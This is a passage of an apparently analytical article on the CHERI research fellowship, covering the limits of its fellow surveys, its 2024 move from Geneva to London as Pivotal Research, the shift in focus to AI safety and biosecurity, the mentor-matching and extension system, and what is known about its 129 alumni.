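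Drop-out makes this worse. The 28 fellows who skipped the last questionnaire may have been busy, or they may have lost interest. The 50 who answered rated their enjoyment between 8 and 9 out of 10 on average. If their average was 8.5 and the missing 28 would have averaged 5, the true average would be about 7.2. The problem is greater for changes in commitment, because that result covers only 25 of the 78 fellows.

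The organiser acknowledged other flaws in the survey. It asked about career plans only at the start, so it missed the simplest way to see whether they had changed. Fellows ranked existential risks in free text, so the organiser had to merge similar answers and break ties at random. AI ranked clearly first both times and climate change fell in the ranking over the summer, a pattern that is probably strong enough to hold despite the rough method.

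The survey had no comparison group, so it could not have shown the program's effect even if every fellow had answered perfectly. Fellows' commitment stayed flat over the summer, but it might have dropped if they had spent those weeks at a bank or a software company, in which case the program helped by keeping it steady. The program may also have had little effect on research skills, since a keen student might have improved about as much while working alone.

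Rejected applicants could have provided a rough comparison. CERI alone turned down more than 600 people that year, and some of them must have come close to getting a place. These applicants would still differ a little from the fellows, and a few would have gone to similar programs. But asking both groups a few years later where they worked would have given funders much better evidence than asking the fellows to predict their own careers.

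## Why the fellowship left Switzerland in 2024, and what it became

CHERI's last Swiss program ended in Geneva on 27 August 2023. On 3 April 2024 the organisation announced that it was now called Pivotal Research and that its next fellowship would take place in London, from 1 July to 30 August. Pivotal Research (2024) called this its fourth fellowship, after the three Swiss summers, and said it had changed its name because its work was no longer confined to projects in Switzerland.

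At the same time, Nederlof stepped down as director and became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, formerly CHERI's program director, and Tilman Räuker, formerly a research manager for technical AI safety at ERA, became co-directors. Research managers, whom CHERI's 2023 announcement had not mentioned, also had a large role in the London program.

In a reply under the announcement, Häberli said that only the fellowship had moved to the UK. It is unclear what part of the organisation stayed in Switzerland. Open Philanthropy (2024) made its grant for the first London summer in Swiss francs, which suggests that Pivotal was still based in Switzerland, and EA Switzerland still listed Pivotal that year among the groups it supports. But Pivotal's fellowship announcements from 2024 to 2026 are all for programs in London and mention no activities in Switzerland. Pivotal may have run something smaller there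 and advertised it elsewhere.

The grant was for CHF 354,860 (about $395,600), 38% more than the foundation gave for the 2023 summer. If it funded the whole program and nothing else, it came to about $26,400 for each of the 15 fellows. Häberli did not mention saving money as a reason for the move, and London is expensive too.

### The argument over London

The commenter who asked the question, Oscar, thought that London's many existing projects on existential risk would help fellows meet more people in the field and find mentors more easily. But he also thought that a London fellowship would be less distinct from ERA and from MATS, a large AI safety research program, and that mainland Europe was more neglected.

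Häberli largely agreed with these points and said the main reason for leaving was Switzerland's comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. In London, fellows would work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Häberli also said CHERI's experience suggested that fellowships alone are a poor way to build a new centre for the field, because they are seasonal and can't keep people in a place for long. Mentors were not a big concern, since Häberli expected most meetings with them to be online. Pivotal still saw value in projects outside the established centres and was considering some.

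CHERI's history supports the point about the network. Nederlof was short of mentors in 2021, and Gooen observed the same year that researchers tended to leave Geneva because the employers were elsewhere. Geneva's main attraction was its policy organisations, but Pivotal could continue policy research in London, and seven of the fifteen fellows in the first London cohort worked on AI governance. London also has the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and has since employed some of Pivotal's alumni.

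CHERI's experience is weaker evidence about whether fellowships can build a new centre. The 2022 fellows had only a week and a weekend together, so 2023 may have been the only year when a whole cohort worked in Geneva all summer. One such summer is little evidence of what five in a row would have done. Häberli's reasoning is plausible even without much data, though, because a fellow who finishes in August and can't find a job in Geneva will leave, however good the summer was.

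Pivotal later made its London program much less seasonal. It ran two cohorts a year from 2025 and began offering extensions of up to six months. Someone who started in February 2026 and took the full extension would still have been working in October, after the summer cohort had ended. The same arrangement could have kept some researchers in Geneva for most of the year, though it would have cost more and they would still have needed employers afterward. CHERI never tried this, so its three summers show only that one short program a year did not create a Swiss centre.

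Häberli's point about mentors slightly weakens the case for London, because fellows can also have video calls from Geneva. The mentors Pivotal advertised for early 2026 included people at MIT, the Hebrew University and Redwood Research in California, who would be far from either city. London's advantage has to come from the other people in the office and the employers nearby. One of the 2024 fellows wrote that being at LISA "places you on the radar of leading organizations". Pivotal picked this quotation for an advertisement, but it describes something that CHERI would have struggled to offer. The 2022 survey found that fellows who met in person made more contacts, which adds little to the case for London because they could do that in a shared office in either city.

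Oscar was right that the fellowship would become less distinct. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (updated November 2026) lists MATS in both Berkeley and London, two more programs in London, and ERA in Cambridge. One of the London programs, LASR Labs, uses the same office as Pivotal. It pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, or about £1,150 a week. In summer 2026 Pivotal paid most fellows £6,000 for nine weeks, or about £670 a week, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. Senior fellows got £8,000. A strong technical candidate with offers from both might well prefer LASR Labs.

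Pivotal attracts many applicants despite the competition. It accepts about 3% of them, compared with 26% at CHERI in 2022. If a cohort has 25 places, that means more than 800 applications, about ten times as many as CHERI received. The move to London can't explain all of this increase, because interest in AI has grown enormously since 2022 and many people apply to several programs. But the Cambridge program accepted only 4% of its applicants in 2022, which suggests that CHERI was at a disadvantage even before that growth.

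It is harder to say how many people the move excluded. CHERI had reached students through Swiss university newsletters, and some of them would probably never have applied to spend a summer in London. In 2024 Pivotal said it was particularly excited about applicants with "little experience but a deep interest" in the research, much as CHERI had been. A program can accept such applicants more easily when it admits one applicant in four than when it admits one in thirty.

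### AI, biosecurity and a choice of mentors

CHERI's earlier fellows had written about subjects as varied as decision theory and settling other planets, but the organisation was already narrowing its focus before it changed its name. In a hiring notice on Tilman Räuker's EA Forum page, with a deadline of 23 February, CHERI sought research managers for its 2024 fellowship in three areas: AI governance, technical AI safety, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Of the fifteen fellows that summer, seven worked on AI governance, six on technical AI safety and two on biosecurity. By March 2025, Pivotal was advertising places in biology only for work on its overlap with AI.

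Pivotal also changed how it matched fellows with mentors. In 2024, applicants sent a preliminary research proposal, and those who got in worked with a research manager to improve it and find a mentor. For summer 2025, Pivotal published a list of mentors and asked people to apply to one or more of them. It said this would make projects well scoped from the start, because the mentors had already thought about which questions were worth answering. It could still match applicants who had no preference, but advised them to apply to ERA as well.

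This avoids the shortage of mentors that Nederlof faced in 2021. It could help newcomers, because they no longer have to come up with a good question on their own, but it could also hurt them, because they compete for a particular mentor with people who may already know that mentor's research well. Applying in 2026 took much more work than applying to CHERI had in 2023. Applicants had to complete a general form, which took most people less than an hour, and a section for each mentor, which took 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants then did a short video interview, a task related to the mentor's work and a personal interview.

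The extensions became a large part of the program. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Räuker, 2025) reported that about 70% of recent fellows were continuing their projects with full funding. Pivotal describes the extensions as being for strong projects, but by April 2026 it was reporting an acceptance rate of about 90%. At that rate, an extension is weak evidence of a project's quality, and the nine weeks are the first part of a longer fellowship for most people who want one. Pivotal's next AI safety program, due to start in London on 18 January 2027, will last 15 weeks, compared with six for the first CHERI program.

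Pivotal Research (2026) announced a separate program for biosecurity, the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, to run at LISA from 3 August to 2 October 2026 with at least 20 fellows and extensions of up to two months. Pivotal used "biodefense" to mean protecting people after attempts to prevent an outbreak have failed, for example by detecting a pathogen early, supplying protective equipment or developing treatments. It expected advances in AI to increase biological risks soon, and thought so few people worked on these defences that even one cohort could matter a lot. Applicants did not need a background in biology.

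Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant for the new fellowship, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological risks. Aman Patel, a member of the foundation's staff, was one of the mentors. The newsletter's July issue listed the fellowship among those with active cohorts a few weeks before it started, presumably because Pivotal had chosen the fellows by then.

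### Seven cohorts and 129 alumni

Häberli, Räuker and colleagues (2026) reported in a call for applications that Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts by April 2026. Pivotal called the first London summer its fourth fellowship and numbered later ones from there, so the seven cohorts include all three Swiss programs. Harvard FAS Career Services (2025) gave the dates of the seventh cohort when it advertised the fellowship to students.

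| Cohort | Dates | Place | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Summer 2021 | Switzerland | Grants covered at most 14 |
| 2 | 4 July to 28 August 2022 | Mostly remote | 21 |
| 3 | 3 July to 27 August 2023 | Geneva | Not stated |
| 4 | 1 July to 30 August 2024 | London | 15 |
| 5 | 3 February to 4 April 2025 | London | Not stated |
| 6 | Summer 2025 | London | Not stated |
| 7 | 9 February to 10 April 2026 | London | Not stated |

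The Swiss summers probably account for a large minority of the alumni. If cohorts 5 to 7 had 20 to 25 fellows each, 75 to 90 of the 129 alumni would be from the London programs and 39 to 54, or 30% to 42%, from the Swiss ones.

This matters for Pivotal's claims about its alumni. Häberli and colleagues wrote that former fellows had gone on to work at UK AISI, Google DeepMind, the governance research centre GovAI and other organisations, and that a handful had founded organisations, including PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. Others had started doctorates at universities including Oxford, Stanford and EPFL. They did not say which cohorts these people came from, so the list as a whole cannot be attributed to the fellowship's time in either Geneva or London. They also named only successes, without saying how many of the 129 these represent.

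In a hiring notice from early 2024, CHERI described former fellows who had published research on AI governance, shaped policy inside governments or become technical AI safety researchers. No one had yet done the fellowship in London, so these people must have come from the Swiss programs, but CHERI gave no names or numbers. One of the 2024 London fellows reported working on a startup and having a place on GovAI's winter fellowship.

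Fellows in London have rated the program highly. Pivotal Research (2024) reported that the 2024 cohort gave it 9.17 out of 10 for overall value and 9.33 for how likely they were to recommend it. It also reported a Net Promoter Score of 88, which is the percentage of people who gave a 9 or 10 for recommendation minus the percentage who gave a 6 or below. In April 2026 Pivotal reported 8.8 for quality, 9.1 for recommendation and a Net Promoter Score of 64. In a group of fifteen, three or four people giving an 8 instead of a 9 would be enough to cause a drop of that size. Häberli and colleagues warned against taking such scores too seriously, since they are easy to game and don't measure the impact of the research.

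*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, provides a more independent check, based on LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs. Of the 67 who listed Pivotal, ten (15%) had later done another fellowship, at one of the nine programs or elsewhere, compared with 11% across all the programs. The gap amounts to only two or three fellows. Clay thought it inefficient that so many people did a second fellowship, but a commenter replied that some career changes take six months of funding and mentoring instead of three.

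Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni across the nine programs were still working in AI safety. Clay produced this estimate quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of working in the field, and warned that it was only a rough indication. People who have left AI safety may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and anyone who still lists CHERI under its old name may be missing from Pivotal's 67. Clay did not estimate how many of these alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship, although several people who run such programs had said they wanted that figure.
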